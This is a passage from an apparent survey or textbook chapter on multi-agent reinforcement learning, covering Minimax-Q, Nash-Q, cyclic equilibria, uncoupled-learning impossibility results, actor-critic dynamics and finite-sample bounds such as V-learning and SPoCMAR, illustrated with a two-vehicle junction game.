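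When several agents each run Q-learning, each agent's environment is non-stationary because the others are also learning, so the convergence proof no longer applies. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) changed the learning rule.

### Minimax-Q

Littman's rule is for two-player zero-sum games. The estimate $Q(s,a,b)$ also depends on the opponent's action $b$, which the agent has to observe, and the value of a matrix game replaces the maximum:

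$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{b} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,b).$$

The agent finds the mixture $\pi$ by linear programming after each stage and plays it, except when it explores.

The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ equals, on average, the matching entry of Shapley's matrix for state $s$, so his contraction argument carries over. The shrinking step size averages out the noise from random transitions. Littman's paper doesn't prove convergence, but Littman and Szepesvári proved it in 1996.

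Minimax-Q's update target doesn't include the opponent's policy. As long as every joint action keeps occurring, its Q-values converge to the same limit whoever the agent trains against. This avoids the non-stationarity problem, but it also means the agent doesn't learn to exploit a weak opponent.

Littman tested the rule on a simplified soccer game, played on a four-by-five grid, in which every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. He trained four policies for a million steps each, then froze each one and trained a challenger to beat it.

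| Learning rule | Training opponent | Games won against a hand-built player | Games won against the trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 76.3% | 0% |

The Q-learner trained in self-play beat the hand-built player more often than any other policy did. Littman attributes this to luck, since its defence happened to suit that opponent. The Q-learner never scored against its challenger. An optimal policy would have won half its games against any challenger. The minimax-Q policies won less than half, so they had not converged after a million steps, but they were much harder to exploit than the Q-learner.

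### Nash-Q and the condition it needs

Outside zero-sum games the minimax value is too pessimistic, because other agents have no particular reason to hurt the learner. Hu and Wellman proposed Nash-Q in 1998 and gave a fuller account in a journal article, Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Each agent keeps a table of Q-values for every agent, treats the tables for a state as a one-shot game (the stage game), and updates with an equilibrium payoff of that game:

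$$V_i(s) \leftarrow \mathrm{Nash}_i\big(Q_1(s,\cdot), \dots, Q_n(s,\cdot)\big).$$

This update need not be a contraction. Equilibrium payoffs can jump when the entries barely change, as in the A-or-B example of the previous section, so a small error in the Q-values can become a large error in $V$.

Hu and Wellman's convergence proof therefore restricts the stage games. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) describes the two cases the proof covers. Either every stage game that arises during learning has a joint action that gives every agent its highest possible payoff, or every one has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which no agent would lose if the others deviated. The proof relies on this restriction because it makes an agent's equilibrium payoff either the maximum or the minimax value of its own table, and neither can change by more than the largest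 change in the table's entries.

The condition must hold for the intermediate Q-values throughout learning, not just for the final ones. Shoham and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely, and hard to check in advance. The junction game violates it at the second update. Start with all values at zero and replace each estimate completely at every update. In the first stage game, both vehicles get their maximum of 3 by pushing, so the condition holds, and Clear is now worth 3 to each. With $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ added wherever the state stays Clear, the second stage game is:

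| | B pushes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes** | 3, 3 | 5.7, 3.7 |
| **A yields** | 3.7, 5.7 | 4.7, 4.7 |

The two vehicles now have their best outcomes in different cells. The game also has no saddle point, because at each of its three equilibria at least one vehicle would do worse if the other pushed more often.

The learners can still converge. If both always select the equilibrium in which A pushes, their values rise to 30 and 10. But if each selects the equilibrium it prefers, both push, and gridlock follows. Hu and Wellman found a similar dependence on equilibrium selection in experiments with two grid games, both of which violated the condition. Learning always converged in the game with a single equilibrium Q-function but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

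### Two attempted repairs

In Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning (2001), the learner labels the other agent as a friend or a foe in advance. It updates with the maximum over all joint actions for a friend and with the minimax value for a foe. Both updates are contractions, so both always converge.

In the junction game, the vehicles don't converge to an equilibrium whether they label each other friends or foes. If they label each other friends, each expects the other to yield and values Clear at 30, so both push and receive 3 each. If they label each other foes, each prepares for an opponent that always pushes, values Clear at 10, and yields. They earn 20 each, but either could earn 10 more by pushing.

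Greenwald and Hall's correlated-Q learning (2003) updates its Q-values using a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, in which a mediator tells each agent which action to play. There are usually many such equilibria, so the rule also needs a criterion for choosing one, such as the highest total payoff. Shoham and colleagues report that it converged in experiments, though this was not proved, and that it found equilibria that needed no mediator. They also question its premise, since the signal the learners compute may not be available when they play.

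### Two games with the same Q-values

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) gave a counterexample showing that this whole family of methods is not a general way to find stationary equilibria. It studied games with two agents, two states and deterministic transitions. In each state only one agent has a choice, and it can keep the turn or send it to the other. The first game below is the paper's example, with $\gamma = 3/4$. The second is an invented variant with two of agent 1's payoffs changed.

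| State, and who chooses | Action | Next state | Agent 1's payoff, first game | Agent 1's payoff, second game | Agent 2's payoff, both games | Equilibrium Q-values of agents 1 and 2, both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, agent 1 | Keep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4, 4 |
| 1, agent 1 | Send | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4, 6 |
| 2, agent 2 | Keep | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7, 4 |
| 2, agent 2 | Send | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3, 4 |

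Neither game has a deterministic stationary equilibrium. If agent 1 sends, agent 2 prefers to send. Agent 1 then prefers to keep, so agent 2 prefers to keep, and then agent 1 prefers to send. Both agents must therefore randomise, even though they always know the state and never move at the same time.

Agent 1 randomises only if keeping and sending are equally good. Keeping for ever is worth $1/(1-0.75) = 4$, so sending must be worth 4 too. In the first game sending gives no immediate reward, so state 2 must be worth $4/0.75 = 16/3$ to agent 1. If agent 2 sends with probability $q$, state 2 is worth $7(1-q) + 3q = 7 - 4q$ according to the Q-values in the table, so $q = 5/12$. In the second game sending gives an immediate reward of 1, so state 2 must be worth only $3/0.75 = 4$, and $q = 3/4$. Agent 1 sends with probability $2/3$ in both games.

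The two games have identical Q-values but different equilibria. A method that turns Q-values into a policy must give the same policy for both games, so it is wrong in at least one of them, even with perfect Q-values and unlimited data. If agent 2 used the first game's probability of $5/12$ in the second game, agent 1 could gain about 0.54 from state 1 by always sending.

Agent 2's two actions both have a Q-value of 4 in its state, so its Q-values don't determine how it should mix them. In a one-shot game such as matching pennies, the other agent's payoffs in the same matrix would determine this, because the mixture has to make that agent indifferent. Here, the agent that has to be indifferent chooses in a different state.

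Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a partner, and that infinitely many games can share one set of Q-values. They also suggest that a method that derived policies from both Q-values and state values might succeed, because the missing $q$ can be recovered from the state value, $7 - 4q$. They knew of no such method.

Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, avoid the obstacle by running a separate no-regret algorithm in every state, with the current Q-values as payoffs. The policy depends on the whole sequence of past Q-values, so two games with the same final Q-values can lead to different policies. In experiments with certain no-regret algorithms, the policies in play converged to the stationary equilibrium of these games. The paper proves convergence for a single agent but not for games.

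### Cyclic equilibria

If value iteration doesn't settle in the first game, what does it do? In turn-taking games, the Nash and correlated updates both reduce to letting the agent in control take its better action. Starting from zero, the choices soon repeat every five rounds. Each round of value iteration adds a stage at the beginning of the game, so the agents play the choices in reverse order:

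| Stage of the cycle | Agent 1 in state 1 | Agent 2 in state 2 | Values of states 1 and 2 to agent 1 | Values of states 1 and 2 to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Send | 6.12, 5.12 | 4.66, 4.66 |
| 2 | Send | Send | 6.82, 4.57 | 6.21, 4.71 |
| 3 | Send | Keep | 6.10, 9.10 | 6.28, 4.28 |
| 4 | Keep | Keep | 5.19, 8.13 | 2.62, 4.37 |
| 5 | Keep | Keep | 5.59, 6.84 | 3.49, 4.49 |

At stage 4, for example, agent 1 gets $1 + 0.75 \times 5.59 = 5.19$ by keeping and $0.75 \times 6.84 = 5.13$ by sending. The other choices in the table are also better than their alternatives, so neither agent can gain by deviating at any stage. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium, and it uses Markov policies without threats. Turn-taking in the junction game is a cyclic equilibrium of length two.

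They prove that value iteration finds a cyclic equilibrium in every game of this type when it selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. They also generated thousands of random turn-taking games, and value iteration ended in a cycle of at most 100 stages in 99.99% of them. They then tested eight update rules on random games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions. In 26% of these games, no rule reached a stationary equilibrium, but the highest-total rule still found a cyclic one about 99% of the time. These games all had deterministic transitions, uniformly random payoffs and $\gamma = 0.75$.

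The cycles can become very long as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the slides for their talk *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006) give a game in which either agent can end play. Agent A gets 1 if it quits and 2 if agent B quits. The cycle has 4 stages at $\gamma = 2/3$, 8 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 693,149 at $\gamma = 0.999999$. The length grows like $0.69/(1-\gamma)$ because that is how long discounting takes to reduce A's payoff of 2 to less than 1. The agents also need a shared clock to know where they are in the cycle.

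*Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997) presents a three-player game that has only cyclic equilibria and no stationary equilibria, even approximate ones. This can't happen with discounted payoffs, by Fink and Takahashi's theorem.

### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

A Nash-Q learner has to know the other agents' payoffs, which they might not reveal. Hart and Mas-Colell called a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustments may depend on everyone's behaviour and its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Independent learners are uncoupled, and they don't observe the other agents' behaviour either.

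Shapley in 1964 and Jordan in 1993 had already given examples of uncoupled rules that cycle in one-shot games. In Jordan's game, three agents have two actions each. The first wants to match the second, the second to match the third, and the third to differ from the first. The only equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes two standard rules that instead settle into a cycle of six joint actions in both Shapley's and Jordan's games. One is fictitious play, in which agents best-respond to the past frequencies of the others' actions, and the other is the replicator dynamic, in which better-than-average actions gain probability. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2011 that in some versions of Jordan's game, the agents earn much more on the cycle than at the equilibrium.

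Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that a better uncoupled rule of this kind would not solve the problem. They considered rules in continuous time,

$$\dot{x}_i = F_i(x_1, \dots, x_n;\, u_i),$$

where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s current mixed action, $u_i$ is its payoff function and $F_i$ is smooth. No such rule leads to Nash equilibrium in all games, or even in all games close to Jordan's.

The proof relies on agent 1 not knowing the other agents' payoffs. Let $x_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ plays its first action. In Jordan's game, agent 1's payoffs $u_1$ depend only on its own action and agent 2's, and at equilibrium agent 1 must be indifferent between its actions. So $u_1$ fixes the equilibrium value of $x_2$ at some number $c$, while the other agents' payoffs determine $x_1$ and $x_3$. Changing those other payoffs slightly moves the equilibrium to new values of $x_1$ and $x_3$ but leaves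 $x_2 = c$, and the learning rule must come to rest there too. Since agent 1 can't distinguish these games, it must keep $x_1$ unchanged whenever $x_2 = c$, for all values of $x_1$ and $x_3$ near the original equilibrium.

Close to the equilibrium, agent 1 therefore responds only to agent 2's deviation. By the same argument, agent 2 responds only to agent 3, and agent 3 only to agent 1. If $y_i$ is agent $i$'s distance from equilibrium, then to a first approximation

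$$\dot{y}_1 = k_1 y_2, \qquad \dot{y}_2 = k_2 y_3, \qquad \dot{y}_3 = k_3 y_1.$$

The growth rates of this system are the three complex cube roots of $k_1 k_2 k_3$. The theorem assumes this product is nonzero, so the roots are evenly spaced on a circle around zero and at least one has a positive real part. If the product is $-1$, for example, the roots are $-1$ and $0.5 \pm 0.87i$, and play spirals away from equilibrium.

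The result holds even with unlimited data and computing power, and even if agents can see each other's mixed actions. It carries over to stochastic games because they include one-shot games as a special case. But it covers only smooth, deterministic rules whose next move depends on current behaviour alone, and it rules out only a guarantee for all games. Uncoupled learners do converge in some important classes, including zero-sum and identical-interest stochastic games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a recent example.

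The theorem also does not rule out randomised search. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell gave an uncoupled rule for games with a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Each agent remembers the last two joint actions. If they were identical and its own action was a best reply, it repeats that action, and otherwise it picks one at random. Play can settle only at a pure equilibrium, and it eventually does, because from any point there is some chance of reaching one twice in a row. This is not much better than trying every joint action. With ten agents, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, there are 1,024 joint actions, and reaching the equilibrium twice in a row takes around a million stages.

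Correlated equilibria are also compatible with the theorem. No-regret learners don't need to know each other's payoffs, and in every one-shot game their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, even if their policies keep cycling.

Letting learning rules use every agent's payoffs doesn't guarantee convergence. In 2023, Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove studied rules that map the current mixed actions continuously to the next ones, or do the equivalent in continuous time, and that leave every Nash equilibrium unchanged. They proved that in some games no such rule converges to the equilibria from all starting points, if convergence has to survive arbitrarily small disturbances.

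The argument is topological. In certain games the equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that robustly drew all play towards the loop would continuously shrink the whole space of mixed actions onto it, which is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not. Such games are degenerate, since a slight change in the payoffs destroys the loop. But a second theorem gives a similar result for approximate equilibria, with a small enough tolerance, in a non-negligible set of games. Neither theorem excludes steering all agents to one equilibrium chosen in advance, because a rule that did so would not rest at the others.

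Weaker guarantees are possible even without shared payoffs. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that adjust their policies in the direction that raises their own payoff. If the agents start close enough to an equilibrium that satisfies a certain stability condition, they converge to it with high probability. Deterministic equilibria generally satisfy the condition, and a version of the method reaches them in finitely many steps. Jordan's game has no deterministic equilibrium. In games with several, such as the junction game, the outcome depends on where learning starts.

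### Chaos and multiple outcomes in actor-critic learning

Many current systems use actor-critic methods instead of Q-learning. A critic estimates how much each state is worth, and an actor, which is the policy, raises the probability of actions that do better than the estimate. Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*, analyse this process in two small games. They assume that agents collect a lot of experience between updates and that the critic learns much faster than the actor. The policies then follow the equation

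$$\dot{\pi}_i(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_i(a \mid s)\Big[\, Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s) + \eta\,\big(-\log \pi_i(a \mid s) - H_i(s)\big) \Big],$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected payoff of agent $i$'s own action against the others' current policies. The last term comes from entropy regularisation, a bonus of size $\eta$ for random behaviour, and $H_i(s)$ measures how random the policy currently is. Without the bonus this is the replicator dynamic, played in every state at once.

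The first game is a two-state version of matching pennies. In one state agent 1 wins if the actions match, and in the other it wins if they differ. The state changes whenever agent 1 plays the first of its two actions. Without the entropy bonus, no equilibrium is stable. At $\gamma = 0$ the policies follow closed loops. At $\gamma = 0.5$ they follow a more complicated path that never exactly repeats. At $\gamma = 0.95$ they are chaotic, and two runs that start a thousandth apart eventually bear no resemblance to each other. The equations contain no randomness, so sampling error can't cause this behavior.

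The payoffs in this game have a constant sum, so subtracting half a point from each makes it zero-sum. Minimax-Q provably finds the game's value, so the failure to settle comes from the learning rule rather than the game. The problem gets worse when the agents are more far-sighted.

With the bonus, simulations from ten random starting points all converged to even randomisation in both states. Geng and colleagues explain this by showing that the bonus steadily contracts the volume of any set of nearby policies, when measured on a logarithmic scale. Contraction alone does not prove convergence, because some chaotic systems also contract volume, so the evidence for convergence in this game comes from the simulations. The bonus also changes where agents settle. They reach a quantal response equilibrium, in which $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(Q_i(s,a)/\eta)$. This coincides with the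 Nash equilibrium in this symmetric game but not in general, so such learners can settle without contradicting Hart and Mas-Colell.

The second game is a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives the other agent $b_1$ in a prosperous state or $b_2$ in a degraded one, with $b_1 > b_2 > c$. The next state is prosperous if both cooperate and degraded otherwise. Learning can end in up to three stable outcomes:

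| What both agents do | When it is stable | Example with $b_1 = 3$, $b_2 = 1.5$, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Always | Every $\gamma$ |
| Cooperate only in the prosperous state | $\gamma > c/b_1$ | $\gamma > 0.33$ |
| Always cooperate | $\gamma > c/(b_1-b_2)$ | $\gamma > 0.67$ |

The second condition compares cooperating forever, worth $(b_1-c)/(1-\gamma)$, with defecting once for $b_1$ and then being stuck in mutual defection. The third is stricter because an agent in the degraded state must be willing to give up $c$ to return to the prosperous state.

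At $\gamma = 0.9$, identical learners in the example game can reach any of the three outcomes, depending on their initial policies. Those that start with little cooperation end in permanent defection. In the simulations, a moderate entropy bonus prevented this, and all runs reached a mostly cooperative outcome, though the bonus also caused occasional defections. A bonus that was too large made behaviour almost random. These results are for two agents with exact value estimates and a separate probability for every action. Geng and colleagues note that with neural networks, the dynamics would depend on the network's architecture.

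### The debate over what learning is for

Shoham and colleagues argued in 2003 that Nash-Q had a more basic flaw than its convergence proof, which was that researchers in the field had not stated what problem they were trying to solve. Nash-Q uses equilibrium both as a step in the algorithm and as the test of success, and they objected to both uses. An equilibrium doesn't determine what an agent should do before the others have reached it. If there are several equilibria, the agents need some outside authority to pick one, and it is then unclear why they need learning to coordinate. It is also not obvious why agents playing a longer game should aim for an equilibrium of each stage game.

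They proposed four separate aims:

- **Description:** finding out how people learn when others are learning too, and testing models against experiments.
- **Distributed control:** giving each of a designer's agents a learning rule so that together they reach a good joint policy.
- **Equilibrium between learning rules:** finding rules such that no agent would gain by switching to a different one.
- **Design of a single agent:** finding the best learning rule against a specified class of opponents.

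Minimax-Q fits the fourth aim in zero-sum games, but they thought Nash-Q fitted none of the aims. They favoured the fourth aim for AI, and cited a competition between automated trading programs in which teams considered their likely opponents but did not compute equilibria.

How much the negative results matter also depends on the aim. A designer who controls every vehicle at the junction can assign the roles or share the payoffs, and so does not have to use uncoupled learning. If the aim is to describe behaviour, a cycle may be an accurate prediction.

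The fourth aim has its own difficulty, which Shoham and colleagues illustrate with the game of chicken. Each of two agents yields or dares. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both dare, each gets 0. If only one dares, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Against an opponent that learns to best-respond, the best policy is to dare every time, because the opponent will learn to yield. But if two designers both choose this policy, their agents will each get 0. An agent therefore teaches its opponent while it learns, and the more sophisticated learner can get the lower payoff.

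In 2007 they published a revised version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which added a fifth aim, using learning to compute equilibria. The same issue included replies. Gordon accepted the list but thought it started too late, since someone has to model the situation and design the interaction before any agent can learn. Mannor and Shamma argued from an engineering perspective, where the designer often chooses the agents' payoffs and the assumptions of economic game theory may not fit. Stone objected to the framing. He wrote that, for AI, multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully describe, and that whether it can work in complex domains was still an open question.

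## How many samples a correlated equilibrium takes to learn, from 2017

Minimax-Q provably converges to the value of a zero-sum game, but only as the amount of learning goes to infinity. Most positive results since 2017 are finite-sample bounds, which limit how far the policies can be from equilibrium after a given amount of play.

### From limits to episode counts

A finite-sample bound gives a number of episodes $K$ for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. After $K$ episodes, the algorithm outputs a joint policy that is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the randomness in training. In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. With $\delta = 0.01$, one training run in a hundred may return a joint policy with no guaranteed limit on that gain.

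Payoffs in this literature usually lie between 0 and 1 at each stage, so the total over $H$ stages is at most $H$. The number of episodes needed typically grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the error in an average of $n$ noisy observations shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ thus takes about four times as much data. The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so making the failure probability $\delta$ ten times smaller adds little.

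*Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) gave an early bound for two-player zero-sum games that continue indefinitely, without episodes or discounting. Its algorithm keeps the set of all transition models that are statistically compatible with the data. It picks the model most favourable to the learner and plays the policy with the best worst-case payoff in that model. If the model is too favourable, playing the policy produces data that correct it. Most later methods also use this principle, called optimism.

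Against any opponent, the learner's total payoff over $T$ stages falls short of the game's value by at most the order of $DS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with $T$. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of joint actions, and $D$ bounds the average time to get from any state to any other, whatever stationary policies the players use.

The bound is useless if $D$ is infinite. As Wei and colleagues explain, an opponent might be able to lock the learner into a bad state, and a learner that doesn't know this yet may enter that state and lose reward at every later stage. They also prove a weaker bound, of order $T^{2/3}$, for games in which the learner can reach every state in bounded time, whatever the opponent does. The junction game violates both conditions because of gridlock.

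Later work mostly avoids the problem by dividing play into episodes, each of which restarts the game. A learner that falls into a trap is then stuck for at most the rest of that episode. Restarting is realistic in a simulator but impossible on a real road.

### Optimistic value iteration and the curse of multiagents

*A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) applied optimism to Shapley's recursion. Before each episode, its method estimates the transition probabilities from all the data so far, then works backwards from the last stage. In each state, it adds a bonus to the estimated payoffs of joint actions that the agents have rarely tried and solves the resulting one-shot game. The agents then play the resulting policies for one episode.

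For two-player zero-sum games, where the players have $A$ and $B$ actions, this takes about $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. (All bounds from here on leave out constants and logarithms.) No method can need fewer than the order of $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ in general. For any number of agents with arbitrary payoffs, a version of the method finds an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium within

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

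episodes, where $A_i$ is agent $i$'s number of actions.

The product in this formula is the curse of multiagents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. At one episode per second, trying each once in a single state at a single stage would take 113 days, or a year and a half with an eleventh agent.

The product appears because the method learns the transition probabilities separately for every joint action. But an agent only needs to know how its own five actions perform against whatever the others are doing.

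### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) turned this observation into an algorithm. It builds on the adversarial bandit learner, a standard tool for one-shot decisions. In each round an adversary assigns a payoff to every action, and the learner picks one action and sees only that action's payoff. With $A$ actions, good bandit learners have regret of order $\sqrt{At}$ after $t$ rounds, however the adversary behaves.

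In V-learning, each agent runs a separate bandit learner for every state and stage. It also keeps one value $V_h(s)$ for each, which starts at the highest possible remaining payoff, $H+1-h$. When play reaches state $s$ at stage $h$ for the $t$-th time, the agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from the bandit learner's current mixture, and observes its own payoff $r$ and the next state $s'$.
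2. It updates the value,
$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\,\big[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\,\big], \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t},$$
where the optimism bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and caps the result at $H+1-h$.
3. It reports $r + V_{h+1}(s')$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, to the bandit learner as the payoff of the chosen action.

The agent never observes the other agents' actions. Its bandit algorithm treats them as part of the adversary, along with the random transitions and the changing continuation values. The regret bound holds against every adversary, so it doesn't depend on the number of other agents. The average regret after $t$ visits is of order $\sqrt{A_i/t}$, so the number of visits an agent needs is proportional to $A_i$, its own number of actions. All agents learn from the same episodes, so the agent with the most actions determines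 how many episodes are needed.

Low regret at each state doesn't yet give an equilibrium, because the bandit learners' payoffs contained continuation values that kept changing. What an agent learned at its 500th visit was a good response to the way the game continued at that time. V-learning therefore outputs a procedure for replaying the training run:

1. Draw one of the $K$ training episodes at random.
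2. In the current state, draw one of the visits to this state at this stage that happened before the drawn episode. Visit $i$ out of $t$ has the weight that its observation carries in $V_h(s)$ after $t$ updates.
3. Play the mixture that the bandit learner used at that visit. The episode of that visit becomes the drawn episode for the next stage.

In a ten-stage version of the junction game, the vehicles might begin with episode 700, play stage 1 as in episode 655 and stage 2 as in episode 610, and continue with an earlier episode at each later stage. The weights favour recent visits because early estimates of continuation values were poor. With ten stages and 100 visits, the oldest 50 get less than 0.1% of the weight.

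The replay restores the match between the bandit learners' payoffs and the way the game continues. At each stage, an agent can then gain no more than its average regret there by deviating, and adding up over the stages bounds its total gain. Jin and colleagues prove that the output is an $\varepsilon$-CCE after about

$$\frac{H^5 S \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. For ten agents with five actions each, the factor 9,765,625 has become 5. The number of agents enters only through a logarithm.

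If the bandit learners satisfy a stricter regret condition, the output is a correlated equilibrium, not just a CCE, but the number of samples grows by another factor of $\max_i A_i$. In two-player zero-sum games, the players can run the replay independently and still have an approximate Nash equilibrium. In general games, a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute, which is why these methods learn a CCE instead.

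Two other papers from the same month have closely related results. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) proves a bound for two agents with one more factor of $H$ than the $H^5$ of Jin and colleagues. It also gives a simple argument that limits how far such bounds could improve. If only one agent has a real choice, finding a CCE is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, which is known to require about $H^3S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) matches the $H^5$ with a variant of V-learning, which leaves a gap of $H^2$ to this lower bound.

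Studying games with more structure has not closed this gap so far. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games in which an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as the total traffic on a road. Its bound still grows with the fifth power of the number of stages, as in the general case.

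### Markov policies and their price

A replay of the training run is awkward to deploy. The agents' behaviour in a state depends on which episode they have drawn, and therefore on the states they passed through earlier. The agents also have to store their old mixtures. For 50 million episodes of ten stages, an agent with five actions needs to store about 2.5 billion numbers, even if it saves only the mixtures that change.

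For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues remove this problem by never letting a value estimate rise. The estimates then approach the game's value from above, and each player can use a weighted average of its old mixtures as a Markov policy. The argument requires all equilibria to have the same value, which is not true in games like the junction game.

In *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, Brown (2022) gives a method that works for general games and makes recommendations that depend only on the current state and stage. Learning runs in parallel at every state until the value estimates stabilise. The number of episodes this takes can be exponential in the horizon but is polynomial in everything else. Brown removes the exponential dependence for games that mix quickly.

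*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) introduced SPoCMAR, the first algorithm to learn a Markov CCE in a number of episodes polynomial in all parameters. It trains the last stage first, freezes the resulting values, then trains the stage before, and so on. Since the continuation values stay fixed while a stage is trained, the average of the joint actions played there can serve directly as the policy. Because the players use bandit learners, the bound again doesn't depend on the number of joint actions.

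Because training works backwards, the agents must reach a state at stage 8, for example, before they have trained stages 1 to 7. SPoCMAR therefore stores a policy for every state and stage that it has learned to reach, and in each round it uses these policies to get to the stage it is training. It assigns the highest possible value to states it can't yet reach reliably, so the agents try to reach them. If the new joint policy reaches such a state often enough, SPoCMAR stores the policy and starts another round. Otherwise it stops and outputs the joint policy.

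The bound is

$$\frac{H^{10} S^3 \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

To compare the methods, take ten stages, 100 states, five actions per agent and a tolerance of 1 out of a maximum total payoff of 10:

| | Output | 2 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic value iteration | Markov | $2.5 \times 10^9$ | $9.8 \times 10^{14}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| V-learning | History-dependent | $5 \times 10^7$ | $5 \times 10^7$ | $5 \times 10^7$ |
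| SPoCMAR | Markov | $5 \times 10^{16}$ | $5 \times 10^{16}$ | $5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Lower bound for any method | Any | $5 \times 10^5$ | $5 \times 10^5$ | $5 \times 10^5$ |

By these formulas, SPoCMAR needs fewer episodes than optimistic value iteration only when there are at least thirteen agents. The formulas give worst-case upper bounds with the constants left out, so they don't predict how long a particular training run would take. The discounted junction game can be solved by hand, but with payoffs rescaled to at most 1 per stage and a tolerance of 0.1, the SPoCMAR formula gives about $10^{14}$ episodes for it.

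Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviews later algorithms that learn a Markov CCE without needing a number of samples that scales with the product of the action counts. One, by Li and colleagues, uses a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and joint action. It learns a CCE from about $H^4S\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ sampled transitions. In the ten-agent example this is $5 \times 10^7$ transitions, a tenth as many as V-learning's episodes contain. Wang extends this kind of bound to games with uncertain transition probabilities, though this requires more samples.

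A simulator can also help with rare states. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that without one, no algorithm can guarantee equilibrium behaviour from every state, because play may never reach some of them. SPoCMAR's guarantee applies from the start of the game. It ensures that the agents rarely enter states where their training was poor, but their behaviour there can be arbitrary.

### What the agents need in order to use the result

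Agents need shared randomness to play a CCE. In V-learning, they need a shared random seed before each episode in which they play the learned policy, but not during training. Because the agents observe the same states, at each stage the seed makes them all draw the same past training episode. SPoCMAR also needs shared random bits during training, because the agents have to play the joint policies they have already learned in order to reach later stages.

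Agents can't in general skip the seed and treat V-learning's training play as its output, because the hardness result of Foster and colleagues also applies to the regret of that play.

In the discounted junction game, flipping a public coin at each stage to pick which vehicle pushes is a CCE. Each vehicle earns 2 per stage on average, for a total of 20, and gridlock never happens. A vehicle that ignores the coin faces an opponent that pushes unpredictably half the time, so its best plan is always to yield, which earns 15.

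If the signal disappears and each vehicle tosses its own coin instead, both push with probability $1/4$ at every stage. The value $v$ to each vehicle satisfies

$$v = 2.25 + 0.9 \times 0.75\, v,$$

so it falls from 20 to about 6.9, and gridlock arrives after four stages on average. Occasional failures are harder to notice. If the vehicles miss the signal in 1% of stages, each still earns about 19.6, but gridlock is now certain in the end, after 400 stages on average. V-learning has the same weakness. With different seeds, each vehicle may replay a part of the training run in which it was the one that pushed.

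A designer could tell the vehicles to yield whenever the signal is missing, which would prevent gridlock as long as they obey. But a vehicle that blocked the signal could then push at every stage and earn 30. The definition of CCE doesn't cover this deviation because it assumes the signal is available.

Even with a perfect signal, the agents may learn a bad CCE, such as the symmetric equilibrium that always ends in gridlock. The bounds also do not cover harm during training. V-learning starts with uniform policies, under which about 94% of ten-stage episodes at the junction would run into gridlock.

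### Learning from fixed data

Offline learning, which uses records of past play, avoids dangerous exploration. It works only if the records contain the right situations, and records of good play alone don't contain them.

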